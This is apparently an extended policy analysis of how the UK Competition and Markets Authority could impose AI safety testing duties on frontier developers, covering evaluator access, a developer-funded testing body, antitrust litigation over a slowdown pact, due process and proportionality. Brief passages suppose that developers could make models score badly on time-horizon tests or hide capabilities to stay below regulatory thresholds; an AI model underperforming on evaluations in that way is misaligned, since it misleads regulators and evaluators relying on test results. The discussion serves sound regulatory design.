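Publication is the easiest requirement to impose. Since 2014, paragraph 17 has let the CMA require a supplier to publish any information about its products that the CMA considers appropriate. The CMA could require every developer to state which tests it ran on a model, on which version, for how long and who ran them. The CMA can also forbid publication, which would matter if a detailed account of a biological test could help somebody make a pathogen.

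An order could also require every developer that redacts an assessment to let the assessor publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR published such a table when Anthropic removed evidence from the November assessment of its research. Buyers could then see what was missing without learning any secrets.

The CMA could forbid a developer from refusing an evaluator an account for a model already on sale. Requiring access to unreleased models and internal records would be harder, because the developer does not sell access to them. The CMA would have to rely on the broader wording of paragraph 10, which lets it require anything it considers appropriate to help a company supply its products to a given standard. It could also ban contract terms that let a developer suppress an evaluator's findings. But its power to ban agreements does not cover terms of employment,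 so it could not cancel a clause that stopped a safety researcher from talking to METR. It might instead require the company to make staff available for interviews.

A developer would probably challenge a minimum testing period by arguing that the "manner" of supplying a model means how a company sells it, not when. The CMA could reply that an eight-week wait makes outside testing possible. The legal case for a full licensing scheme, which would ban the sale of a model until a regulator approves it, looks weaker. Paragraph 22 allows an order to forbid something unless the CMA or another person agrees, but only if another paragraph already allows the order to forbid it. No other paragraph contains a general power to ban the sale of a product.

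The CMA could perhaps require tests during training if the developer intended to sell the model, but a cap on the computing power used in training would regulate research rather than supply, because training a model does not supply anything to anyone. Paragraph 20 is the exception, since it allows any provision that the person making the order considers appropriate in the interests of national security. A minister who had intervened on that ground could in principle use it to limit training, although the inquiry group would first have to find harm to competition.

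Adding AI safety as a ground for intervention might not be enough by itself. When ministers added financial stability and public health emergencies to the merger rules, they also inserted paragraphs into Schedule 8 that allowed orders to serve those aims. Both paragraphs apply only to mergers, so an AI safety ground for market investigations would probably need its own paragraph.

Companies can promise more than the CMA can order. Under *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 164* (2002), the undertakings they give are not limited to the Schedule 8 list, so a developer could bind itself to a slower pace of training. The same section requires an order to state what the companies must do or stop doing, so a duty to "develop AI responsibly" would be too vague.

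Most of these limits would also apply under the digital markets regime. According to Better Regulation's *Pro-competition orders* (2024), an order to a firm with strategic market status can draw on the same list.

### Companies and conduct abroad

Most frontier training takes place outside the UK. Section 86 of the Act allows an order to cover a person's conduct abroad only if that person is a UK national, is incorporated in the UK, or carries on business there. Section 86 was written for mergers, but section 164 applies it to market investigations.

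The Court of Appeal interpreted "carrying on business" broadly in 2014. The Competition Commission had blocked the paint company Akzo Nobel from buying an Italian supplier, and the group's Dutch parent company argued that only its subsidiaries did business in Britain. The court disagreed because of how closely the parent managed the group's operations. An American developer with a London office and thousands of British customers would therefore find it hard to avoid an order by citing its corporate structure. An order might not apply to a foreign developer that posts a model online for anyone to download and has no British staff or customers.

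A developer could also respond to an order by leaving the British market. Suppose it makes £150 million a year in profit from British customers, and an order delaying its new models worldwide would cost it £500 million a year. It would lose less by leaving. If the order delayed only British sales, at a cost of £20 million, the developer would probably stay, but criminals abroad could use the new model to attack a British hospital. The CMA would have the most practical influence over measures that cost little to apply worldwide, such as publishing test results or giving evaluators access to models.

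### A testing body paid for by developers

A more ambitious order from the CMA could follow the model of open banking, in which companies pay for a body that writes a common standard. For frontier developers, this could be a standard for AI testing.

The open banking order applied to nine named banks. Section 164 permits an order to describe the companies it covers rather than name them, and an AI order would do better to cover any company that sells a model in Britain above a certain level of capability. A new developer would then have to comply as soon as it met that description. Schedule 8 allows different rules for different classes of company, so smaller developers could have lighter duties.

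**Who sets the standard.** A board of evaluators, business customers and insurers, led by an independent chair, could write the standard with advice from the UK AI Security Institute. Developers would need to give technical advice but should not hold a majority on the board. Paragraph 21 lets an order leave matters to be decided later, so the standard could change without a new investigation. The CMA would still have to set the limits of the board's discretion.

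An order could require developers to fund the body in proportion to their British sales. If the body cost £50 million a year, a developer with 40% of those sales would pay £20 million and one with 2% would pay £1 million. A fixed formula would stop developers from cutting the budget after an embarrassing result.

The order could appoint a monitor to check compliance and settle disputes between the companies, and the monitor's decisions would bind both the companies and the CMA. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a market investigation order. Section 167 of the Act also lets anyone who suffers loss from a breach sue the company, unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply. A hospital harmed by an attack could sue a developer without being its customer, but it would have to prove that the attack would have failed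 if the developer had run a test the order required, which could be very hard.

The standard is the part most likely to fail. An open banking engineer could check whether an app had received the right account data, but a testing body would have no equally clear way to check whether its tests could catch a dangerous model. The developers would know their own models best, and many outside experts would have worked with those developers, so the body could easily settle on tests that every developer already passes. Such a standard might be worse than none, because buyers would trust it and developers could point to it after an accident.

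The order could therefore begin with duties that are easier to check. Developers would have to disclose which tests were run, give evaluators a set amount of time, and let them report what they could not see. The body could add pass marks once evaluators agreed on what counts as a good result. The CMA would also need to decide at the outset who supervises the body, because confusion about that nearly caused open banking to fail.

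### How far models could change first

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that AI's "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software. At that rate, the horizon would double 6.7 times during a 24-month review, growing about a hundredfold.

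| Route to a binding duty | Time limit | Growth in task length if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Undertakings at the end of a market study | 12 months | 10 times |
| The government's proposed single review | 24 months | 100 times |
| The proposed review with its extension | 30 months | 320 times |
| The present study, investigation and remedies, with extensions | 46 months | 7,000 times |

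The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The last row would imply tasks lasting around a century, which is a good reason not to treat the arithmetic as a forecast. Being able to work for a hundred times as long also does not make a model a hundred times as dangerous. But a group that chose its tests in the first month would be making rules for models very different from those it had studied.

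The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in the 3.6-month figure, in either direction, would put growth over 24 months between about 65 and 170 times. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A plausible error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low, so the 27-hour figure might really be 12 hours or 62. The doubling time might also be biased if the human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

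### Interim duties and orders that adjust

Interim measures would do little about the delay, because in a market investigation the CMA can impose them only after publishing its final report, and only to stop companies from doing something that would frustrate the eventual remedy. A developer could release several models before the report is published.

Parliament could allow earlier measures in the Competition Reform Bill. It would make sense to limit them to duties that are cheap to meet and easy to reverse, such as keeping test records and telling the CMA before a major release. An interim ban on training would impose much of the burden of a final remedy before the group had found any harm. Without new powers, undertakings at the end of a market study are the quickest route to a binding duty, but the companies must agree to them.

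An order can also adjust as models change. The price cap for prepayment energy customers followed a formula, so the CMA did not need a new investigation whenever wholesale prices moved. *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 87* (2002) also lets an order authorise the CMA to give later directions on how to carry it out. Those directions must serve the duties already in the order, so the CMA could specify a new test for hacking but probably could not turn a duty to publish results into a duty to stop training.

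A poorly chosen formula could make the testing requirement grow too quickly. Suppose an order required one day of outside testing for each hour of a model's time horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon would need 27 days of testing, but a frontier model a year later would need about 270. Developers might leave the British market or make their models score badly on time-horizon tests to reduce the requirement.

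A more workable order would require a new evaluation whenever a developer's best model had doubled its horizon since the last evaluation. At the present rate of progress, that would mean about three fixed-length evaluations a year, and fewer if progress slowed. The rule would also suit the evidence better, because an error that made every horizon 2.3 times too high would cancel out when the CMA compared one model with another, but would badly distort a threshold set at, say, 100 hours.

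The weakness of this trigger is that someone has to measure the horizon. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and a developer that controls the test conditions can influence the result. The order would need a second trigger that is harder to manipulate, such as a fixed six-month interval.

### New competitors and safer ones

An inquiry group might try to make cloud computing cheaper for new developers, or help customers switch between models. On Gan's figures, such remedies would make frontier development more dangerous if they added another company to the race. A developer with a comfortable lead can also delay a release without falling behind, and a remedy that removed that lead would make delay harder. Pryor, a critic, argues that intervening on competition grounds could undermine safe development.

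Safety duties can protect the companies that are already ahead. If a full evaluation costs £20 million, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with £10 billion in sales and 20% for one with £100 million. The smaller company may give up. Customers would then have less choice and might be no safer, since two companies are enough for a race.

Some new entrants would add little or nothing to the race between frontier developers, though. A new evaluator adds scrutiny. A company that builds medical software on another developer's model does not train a frontier model, and a small developer two years behind the leaders puts little pressure on their release dates. The group could help these businesses while applying expensive duties only above a capability threshold. Some developers might stop just below the threshold to avoid the cost. That would be a fairly good outcome if the threshold measured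 danger well, but a poor measure would reward companies for hiding what their models can do.

The case for making it easier to switch models is more evenly balanced. If customers can move to a new model within a day, the first developer to release one gains more, so each has a stronger reason to hurry. But customers can also leave quickly after an accident or a bad test result, which gives developers a reason to take care. Customers can only react to problems they know about, so it would be sensible to have developers publish comparable test results before making switching easier.

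### Slowing down by agreement

Developers could agree to test for longer or train more slowly without waiting for an order. In the United States, they may already have faced a court case over such an agreement.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied two days later that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

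On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American ban on agreements that restrain trade, and seek an injunction and three times their losses. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk.

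The subscribers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and may not need to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise.

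The plaintiffs will still have to prove an agreement. A company that slows down alone, hoping that others will follow, has not made one, and a conversation about safety is not necessarily a promise to delay. The plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers lost something. If each of 10 million subscribers got a service worth $1 a month less for six months, the companies would owe $180 million after the damages are tripled. Google could afford that, but it would be odd to have to pay it for a safety measure.

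The case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, when Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the four plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other subscribers. No ruling appears to have followed.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The proposal, associated with Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, does not appear to have become law, and the complaint in *Buist* relies on there being no exemption.

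Political support for the companies' exemption request looks weak. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the exemption as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

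Many antitrust specialists also think an exemption is unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of experts. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

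A letter of this kind would reassure companies about the government but not about private plaintiffs, who could still sue. It would also suit plans that restrain little competition, such as sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, much better than plans that restrain a great deal, such as a promise to delay every new model for six months. Existing law may already allow the sharing but forbid the delay, even though the delay would do more to slow a race.

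### When an order protects a company

The plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule, and a company that obeys the resulting rule is in a much stronger legal position than one that made a deal with its rivals.

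Schedule 3 to the UK's Competition Act 1998 fairly clearly exempts agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements to the extent that companies make them to comply with a legal requirement, which would include a market investigation order. If an order imposed an eight-week testing period, developers could wait eight weeks and make whatever arrangements the order required, but the exemption would not cover an extra four weeks that they agreed on privately. A company that volunteered an undertaking would have a weaker claim that it acted under a legal requirement.

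Britain also has its own form of waiver, under which the same schedule lets a minister exclude agreements from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. They could also exclude an agreement among AI developers, without a market investigation. But the developers would have to want the agreement, and a company that refused to join could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

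A British order or waiver does not bind American courts. The companies' best argument in an American court would be that they had not agreed with each other on anything. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a city's rent cap was not a conspiracy among landlords, because the city had imposed it on them. Similarly, five developers that separately obeyed the same testing rule would not have conspired merely because they all waited eight weeks.

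They could also argue that a foreign government had compelled them, but that defence requires real compulsion. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers accused of restricting the cover available to Americans argued that British law allowed their conduct. The Supreme Court let the claims proceed because British law did not require the conduct. A British waiver would have the same weakness, as would the White House accord of September 2026, which the companies signed voluntarily.

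Even a compulsory British order might not be enough to establish the defence. Under the American agencies' guidelines, it normally applies only where the company could carry out the required conduct entirely within the foreign country. Delaying a release in London would meet that condition, but pausing a training run in Texas would not. Private litigation can also take a long time. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C producers in 2005 and won about $147 million at trial in 2013. An appeals court dismissed the case only in 2021, on the ground that Chinese law had required the producers to fix prices.

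The funded testing body would carry the greatest risk under American antitrust law, because it would bring rivals together to discuss how long tests should take. An independent board could reduce that risk by taking evidence from each developer separately and setting the testing period itself. The CMA could then put the period in the order, so that no developer had to agree to it.

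## Due-process objections and the replies to them

When the CMA accuses a company of running a cartel, the company can read the charge, inspect the CMA's file and appeal on the facts. Its rights are weaker in a market investigation, partly because the CMA is not accusing it of breaking the law. But an order made after the investigation can cost the company as much as a fine, so critics argue that companies deserve similar protection in both cases.

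### Knowing in advance what will bring an order

People should be able to find out what the law requires of them before it is enforced against them. A no-fault power seems to break this principle, because a company can obey every law and still receive an order. Freshfields (2026), a law firm that often acts for companies in these cases, expects the proposed consumer test to make the problem worse, because companies would find it harder to defend themselves against a more subjective finding.

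The usual reply is that an order applies only to the future. Companies can respond to the provisional findings before an order is made, and the CMA can fine them only if they later break it. The uncertainty therefore does not expose anyone to punishment for conduct they could not have known was wrong.

This objection is stronger when the harm is AI risk. Evaluators have no settled pass marks, so an AI developer would have to guess which test results would alarm a regulator, whereas a bank can expect confusing overdraft charges to attract attention. The CMA could reduce the problem by publishing, early in an investigation, which capabilities concern it and what evidence would reassure it. Some developers already publish similar information in their safety policies.

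### Investigator, judge and enforcer

People who have spent a year building a case tend to read new evidence as support for it. Britain guards against this mainly by having independent panel members decide the case, but the government wants to replace the panel through the Competition Reform Bill.

Under the UK government's proposal, sub-committees of the CMA's Board would take the main decisions, as they already do in the digital markets regime. At least half the members would be non-executive directors or experts from an outside pool. The rest could be senior staff, who currently have no vote on these decisions, and one of them could chair the sub-committee. A finding of harm would still need a two-thirds majority. In a sub-committee of three staff and three outsiders, that means four votes, so the staff would have to persuade at least one outsider.

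The government's main argument against the panel system is accountability. The CMA's leaders answer to Parliament for its performance, but the law keeps them out of some of its most important decisions. The government also expects decisions to be more consistent, and faster because case teams could send information requests and settle redactions without going through an inquiry group. It adds that no other country has such a panel, which makes the system hard to explain to foreign businesses.

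Freshfields replies that the CMA's leaders should be accountable for policy, not for what it calls quasi-judicial decisions about the evidence in a particular case. It points out that the government gave no examples of inconsistent decisions. It also notes that an earlier government defended the two-stage system in 2011, partly because it helped satisfy the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

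Other critics are less hostile. CCIA's *Refining the UK's competition regime* (2026) accepts that accountability could improve, but warns of less business expertise and more confirmation bias. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* broadly supports the sub-committees, but describes the panel as an important check in a system without merits appeals.

If the panel is abolished, Freshfields wants other protections. After the provisional findings, companies would get access to the whole case file, with safeguards for confidential material, instead of the CMA's summary, or "gist", of the evidence. Freshfields cites a 2025 merger case, *Spreadex*, in which a mistake in the CMA's summary came to light only after the company had appealed. A more powerful procedural officer would settle disputes about access and timing, and might chair hearings. The tribunal would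 hear full merits appeals.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* describes the outside members, the two-thirds rule and review by an expert tribunal as robust checks. The CMA also expects to set out further safeguards against confirmation bias in rules and guidance. These would give weaker protection than a statute, since the CMA can rewrite its guidance. Access to the file seems the most useful of the critics' demands. It would help the people with the strongest motive to look for mistakes find them, while leaving the Board as accountable as the government wants.

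Members of an independent panel can have conflicts of interest, as the BAA litigation showed. One member of the group that ordered the airport sales, Peter Moizer, had advised a pension fund with links to Manchester Airports Group, which was interested in buying an airport. In December 2009 the Competition Appeal Tribunal found apparent bias, which means that a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, whether or not there was any. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in October 2010 and restored the report. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, and BAA lost a second round of litigation over whether circumstances had changed too much for the sale of Stansted to go ahead. The litigation only delayed the sale, and Manchester Airports Group eventually bought Stansted.

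Such conflicts would be much more common in AI, because so many evaluators and other experts have ties to developers. Excluding everyone with these ties would rule out much of the available expertise, but a lax rule would give every developer grounds for challenge. The objection is therefore stronger for AI, and the outside members of an AI inquiry would need to disclose their interests before it began.

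### What the courts check

One objection is that judicial review protects companies from absurd or unfair decisions but not from merely mistaken ones. A company that thinks the CMA weighed the evidence wrongly cannot ask the tribunal to weigh it again. In the United States, by contrast, companies can challenge a regulator's conclusions about a merger on the merits (Batchelor, Luoma and Wolfe, 2024, *UK Court of Appeal Signals Greater Scrutiny of CMA Merger Decisions*).

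British judicial review has nevertheless undone several remedies. The first important case concerned supermarkets. In 2008 the Competition Commission found that some large grocery stores faced little local competition, which gave the larger stores an extra £105–125 million a year in profits. It recommended a "competition test" for planning applications. Under the test, a retailer with few rivals within a ten-minute drive would not be allowed to build or extend a large store if that would give it 60% or more of the area's grocery floor space.

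Tesco accepted the Commission's facts but attacked its reasoning about the remedy. The Commission had found that the test would stop 24% of larger stores from extending. It assumed that when the test blocked one retailer, another would come forward to meet the demand. But its own report showed that 160 of the 186 stores that had faced one competitor or none in 2000 were still in that position in 2006. Tesco also argued that the Commission could hardly rely on prompt replacement when it said it could not predict the number, timing or location of new stores (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Tesco plc v Competition Commission*, 2009).

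The tribunal ruled for Tesco, finding that the Commission did "not fully and properly assess" the risk of harm to consumers (quoted in Tesco's announcement, 2009). It also faulted the Commission's assessment of proportionality. Oxera's *Competition policy and remedies* (2009) reports that the tribunal criticised the Commission for apparently assuming that its remedies would remove all the harm, without considering that the problem might persist for many years.

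Tesco's victory was narrow because the tribunal sent the question back without finding the test unreasonable. After further work, the Competition Commission (2009) concluded that the test's benefits would substantially outweigh its costs and recommended it again, but governments appear never to have adopted it.

Barclays won a similar case in October 2009. The Commission had decided to ban lenders from selling payment protection insurance at the same time as a loan. This insurance covers repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job, and borrowers who bought it with the loan rarely compared insurers. The tribunal rejected Barclays' challenge to the Commission's analysis of competition, but quashed the ban because the Commission had not properly considered the convenience borrowers would lose. After another year's work the Commission decided on the ban again. It took effect in April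 2012, after a mis-selling scandal had destroyed most of the market.

In the private hospitals case, an appeal changed the result as well as the reasoning. In April 2014 the CMA ordered the hospital company HCA to sell one or two of its central London hospitals, relying partly on a comparison of what HCA and a rival charged insurers. During the appeal, HCA's advisers examined the data and found errors. The CMA accepted that it had made mistakes, and the tribunal quashed the order. In 2016 the CMA again found that competition was weak, but decided that a forced sale would be disproportionate, partly because new hospitals were likely to open.

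HCA also wanted a new inquiry group to reconsider the case, but the Court of Appeal let the original one continue. JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA's Competition Regime* warns that under the new model, quashed decisions would return to the same decision-making body, which might repeat its earlier reasoning. That risk already exists under the panel system, although the original group did change its mind about HCA.

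The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Cérélia Group Holdings SAS & Anr v CMA* (2024) gives the fullest recent account of how closely the tribunal should review CMA decisions. It is a merger case, but the *Enterprise Act 2002* applies the same principles of review to market investigations. Cérélia, which made supermarkets' own-brand pastry and pizza dough, had bought the Jus-Rol brand. Together they supplied 60% to 80% of the market, and the CMA ordered Cérélia to sell Jus-Rol.

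The court said that how closely judges scrutinise a decision depends on the kind of decision and on whether they have the training, experience or advice to assess it. They look lightly at political judgements, such as broad economic policy, and closely at decisions about fundamental rights. The tribunal includes economists as well as lawyers, so it can examine in detail whether the CMA had "adequate material" for its conclusions. It may take its own view of a contract or a set of statistics, but should defer more to the CMA when the evidence is complex and conflicting.

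Cérélia still lost after arguing that Bells, a smaller supplier based mainly in Scotland, could expand enough to keep prices down. The Court of Appeal found the evidence on this mixed, and the CMA's conclusion stood. In a merits appeal, a tribunal that read the same evidence differently could have replaced the CMA's view with its own. Freshfields considers the present standard of review "very light-touch" in practice, whereas the UK government says the standard allows robust scrutiny of the CMA's evidence while limiting cost and delay.

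On the court's own account, the objection is stronger for AI. The tribunal's members are trained to question a price comparison, but few of them could judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so they would probably give the CMA the most discretion on the questions that matter most. A merits appeal would not solve this, since the tribunal would then have to answer those questions itself. Adding members with technical training, or letting the tribunal appoint its own experts, would help under either standard of review.

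### Burdens on the innocent

An order that burdens blameless companies also affects their property rights. Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as individuals. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British public authorities, including the CMA, to respect that right.

The protection still allows the state to control how people use property, or even take it, if it does so lawfully and in the public interest, and strikes a fair balance between the public's needs and the owner's. In *James v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a law that let long-term tenants buy their homes from landlords, including the Duke of Westminster's estate, even though the landlords had done nothing wrong. Innocence is therefore not a defence to a no-fault order, but it strengthens the owner's claim to a fair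 price when the state forces a sale.

A rule that makes a developer publish test results or wait eight weeks controls the use of its property without taking it. If the threatened harm is large enough, that burden is easier to defend than many ordinary competition remedies, so the property objection is weaker. The objection is stronger against an indefinite ban. If a developer had spent £1 billion on a model that would be obsolete within a year, an order keeping it off the market for that year would destroy most of the model's commercial value, even though the company still owned it.

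A uniform waiting period would also be unfair to careful developers, because a company that had tested its model for months would wait as long as one that had barely started. The order could deal with this by letting developers release models early if an independent evaluator confirmed that they had already completed the required tests.

### Ministers and the outcome

Ministers may be able to sway an inquiry group without telling it what to decide, by influencing who runs the CMA and what it treats as important. Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham's premiership* reports that Marcus Bokkerink lost his post as the CMA's chair after the government appeared dissatisfied with the CMA's plans to support growth. Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, replaced him. The government also issued a new "strategic steer", a published statement of its priorities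 for the CMA, which stressed growth and investment. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA has since intervened less in many areas.

Freshfields argues that bringing the Board into individual decisions would give ministers, and companies that lobby them, more opportunity to influence a case. Even without instructions, Board members might try to guess what the government wanted. The CMA supports the new model but is concerned, partly for the sake of its independence, about a separate proposal to give the minister a formal role in more of its guidance.

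The government answers that the CMA would still decide cases independently and that the Board would be accountable to Parliament. Parliament provides some check. When its Business and Trade Committee approved Gurr's permanent appointment, it asked ministers to reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual decisions. It also suggested they consider requiring Gurr to stay out of any decision on whether to designate Amazon. He then did so voluntarily.

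AI makes political pressure on the CMA more likely. A government that wanted developers to build data centres in Britain might prefer the CMA not to investigate them. One that had just suffered a serious cyberattack might want an order within days, whatever the evidence. A public record of ministers' contacts with the CMA during a case would help in both situations. If ministers want to overrule the CMA on national security grounds, they should use the formal power of intervention, which requires a public notice.

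### Proving a rare disaster

Competition authorities usually study harm that has already happened, such as a decade of rising prices. With AI, they might have to act to prevent a kind of disaster that has never occurred, and they could learn little from a clean record. Suppose every new frontier model had a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of 30 releases in a row without one would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so thirty safe releases would be fairly good evidence that the risk is below 10%. But if the risk were 1%, the chance of the same clean record would be 74%.

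Ruling out a 1% risk per release with similar confidence would take about 300 safe releases. At 15 such releases a year, that would take 20 years, and the early models would be weak evidence about the later ones. Neither a regulator nor a developer can therefore use the record of past releases to settle how large the risk is.

An inquiry group would have to prove its case in parts. It could establish some facts to the ordinary standard of more likely than not, for example that a model can find serious flaws in hospital software and that users can get around its safeguards. It could then estimate a range for the chance that someone would use the model to cause a disaster, and explain what the range depends on. Stating only that the consequences would be terrible might not be enough, since an American court faulted regulators in the 2016 MetLife case for not assessing how likely the insurer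 was to fail.

European product regulation offers a precedent. In 1998 the EU banned several antibiotics from animal feed because bacteria might become resistant to them and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, had broken no rule, and a scientific committee advising the EU had not found an immediate danger. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002. It ruled that authorities could act before the danger was proven, but only after a thorough scientific assessment and not on a purely hypothetical risk.

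That standard is sensible for AI too, although the ban rested on a feed-safety law, not a competition power. A laboratory test in which a model helped novices complete a dangerous procedure would be evidence of more than a hypothetical risk. Reasoning about the goals a future model might have would be much weaker support for an order, even if it turned out to be right.

### Secret evidence and borrowed expertise

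The evidence for such an order would often be secret. Some of it would be commercially sensitive, such as how a developer trains its models or when it plans to release them. Some would be dangerous to publish, such as the questions used to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons or the method that defeated a safeguard.

The CMA already has a way to protect commercial secrets. It can let a company's outside lawyers and economists see a rival's data if they promise not to share it with their client. In 2013 the tribunal held that the Competition Commission had given hospital companies' advisers too little access to the data behind its provisional findings. HCA's later discovery of errors shows why such access matters. A similar arrangement could work for AI, but a developer would need advisers who understood the evidence and did not also work for its rivals, and few such advisers exist.

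Security secrets are harder to handle. In some British terrorism and immigration cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party, but usually cannot discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it. This would be a poor way to test a claim about a developer's own model, because the developer's engineers are the people most likely to spot a mistake. Showing the developer the full results for its own model and keeping only the evidence about other companies secret would usually be better.

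The CMA would also depend on the developers to explain the technology. Due-process rules mostly protect a weaker party from a powerful state, but here the developer may have hundreds of specialists and the inquiry group only a few. The developer's experts could find the flaws in any order it disliked, as HCA's did. But if the CMA had underestimated a danger, nobody with the same access to the data would have a reason to object. Outsiders may be able to challenge the decision in court, but they could not identify errors in data they had not seen.

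One answer is to appoint someone to argue for the people at risk. The UK AI Security Institute could advise the inquiry group independently of the developers, and a separate advocate for the public could see the same file as the companies' advisers. This would make the process slower and more expensive, but it would correct an imbalance between the companies and the public that better rights for companies would increase.

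### What proportionality would ask of a delay

In *Tesco* the tribunal asked four questions about a remedy:

1. Will it achieve its aim?
2. Does it go further than the aim requires?
3. Is there a less burdensome remedy that would work equally well?
4. Are its harmful effects out of proportion to the aim?

Suppose an inquiry group wanted to order developers to wait eight weeks between finishing a model and selling it, and Parliament had already let the group count harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, the delay cost customers £40 million, saved them £10 million through fewer faults and reduced expected harm to outsiders by £200 million. That £200 million could represent a 1% chance of a £50 billion disaster, if tests during the eight weeks would prevent four in ten such disasters. If developers also lost £60 million in profits, the order would cost £100 million and bring benefits of £210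 million.

To show that the order would work, the group would need evidence that testing would prevent four in ten disasters. If it assumed that testing would prevent them all, it would put the benefit to outsiders at £500 million and repeat the Competition Commission's mistake in *Tesco*. It would also have to consider whether developers would spend the eight weeks testing, and whether they would use the new model internally in the meantime, which might still cause harm.

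Eight weeks might also be longer than necessary. If the slowest important test takes three weeks, the group would have to justify the other five, and it could not do so by saying that more time is always safer.

A less burdensome order might let evaluators start before training ended, so that most of the testing caused no delay. Another might allow sales to a few hundred vetted customers while testing continued. The group would have to consider both options but could reject either if it would be less effective. Early testing may miss abilities that appear late in training, and even vetted customers can lose control of their accounts.

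The remaining question is whether the harm the order does is out of proportion to the danger. *Barclays* suggests that the group would have to count ordinary benefits lost through delay, including convenience. If the new model would help hospitals to find security flaws, waiting would leave those flaws open for another eight weeks. On the other side, the result depends heavily on the chance of a disaster:

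| Chance of a £50 billion disaster | Total benefit of the delay | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £210 million | £100 million | Gain of £110 million |
| 1 in 220 | About £101 million | £100 million | Roughly even |
| 1 in 1,000 | £30 million | £100 million | Loss of £70 million |

If experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, the order would pass throughout the range. If they ranged from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000, the group could still defend some delay as insurance against an irreversible loss, but it would have to say openly that it was choosing to do so. The tribunal would probably accept a well-explained judgement of this kind, and would be less likely to accept a single precise figure that nobody could support.

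### Safeguards matched to the remedy

The tribunal also said in *Tesco* that an authority may need to investigate more deeply when a remedy is more intrusive or its effects are less certain. The same principle could apply to the rest of the procedure. Full court-style protection for every order would make even a duty to publish test results take years, whereas the lightest procedure would be unfair to a company that might lose a whole product. One workable scale would be:

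| Order | Evidence | Procedure | Review and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish which tests a developer ran | Buyers more likely than not lack the information | Consultation on a provisional decision | Judicial review; expires after five years |
| Give outside evaluators access | Present access probably misses important faults | The above, plus an independent officer to settle disputes over secrets | Judicial review; expires after three years |
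| Delay each release by several weeks | Proven facts about the model and its safeguards, with a range for the risk | Access to the file for outside advisers, and a public advocate | Fast judicial review with technical members; expires after one year |
| Ban a release indefinitely or force a sale | Strong evidence that no milder order would work | Decision by people who took no part in the investigation | Merits appeal; regular reassessment of a ban, and a minimum price for a sale |

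This would also be a compromise in the panel dispute. Board sub-committees could handle the lighter orders, where speed matters more and mistakes are easy to reverse, while an independent group kept the decisions that could destroy a product or break up a company. The CMA would have to transfer a case to the independent group as soon as it seriously considered one of those remedies, because otherwise the sub-committee could settle the facts first and leave the group little to decide.

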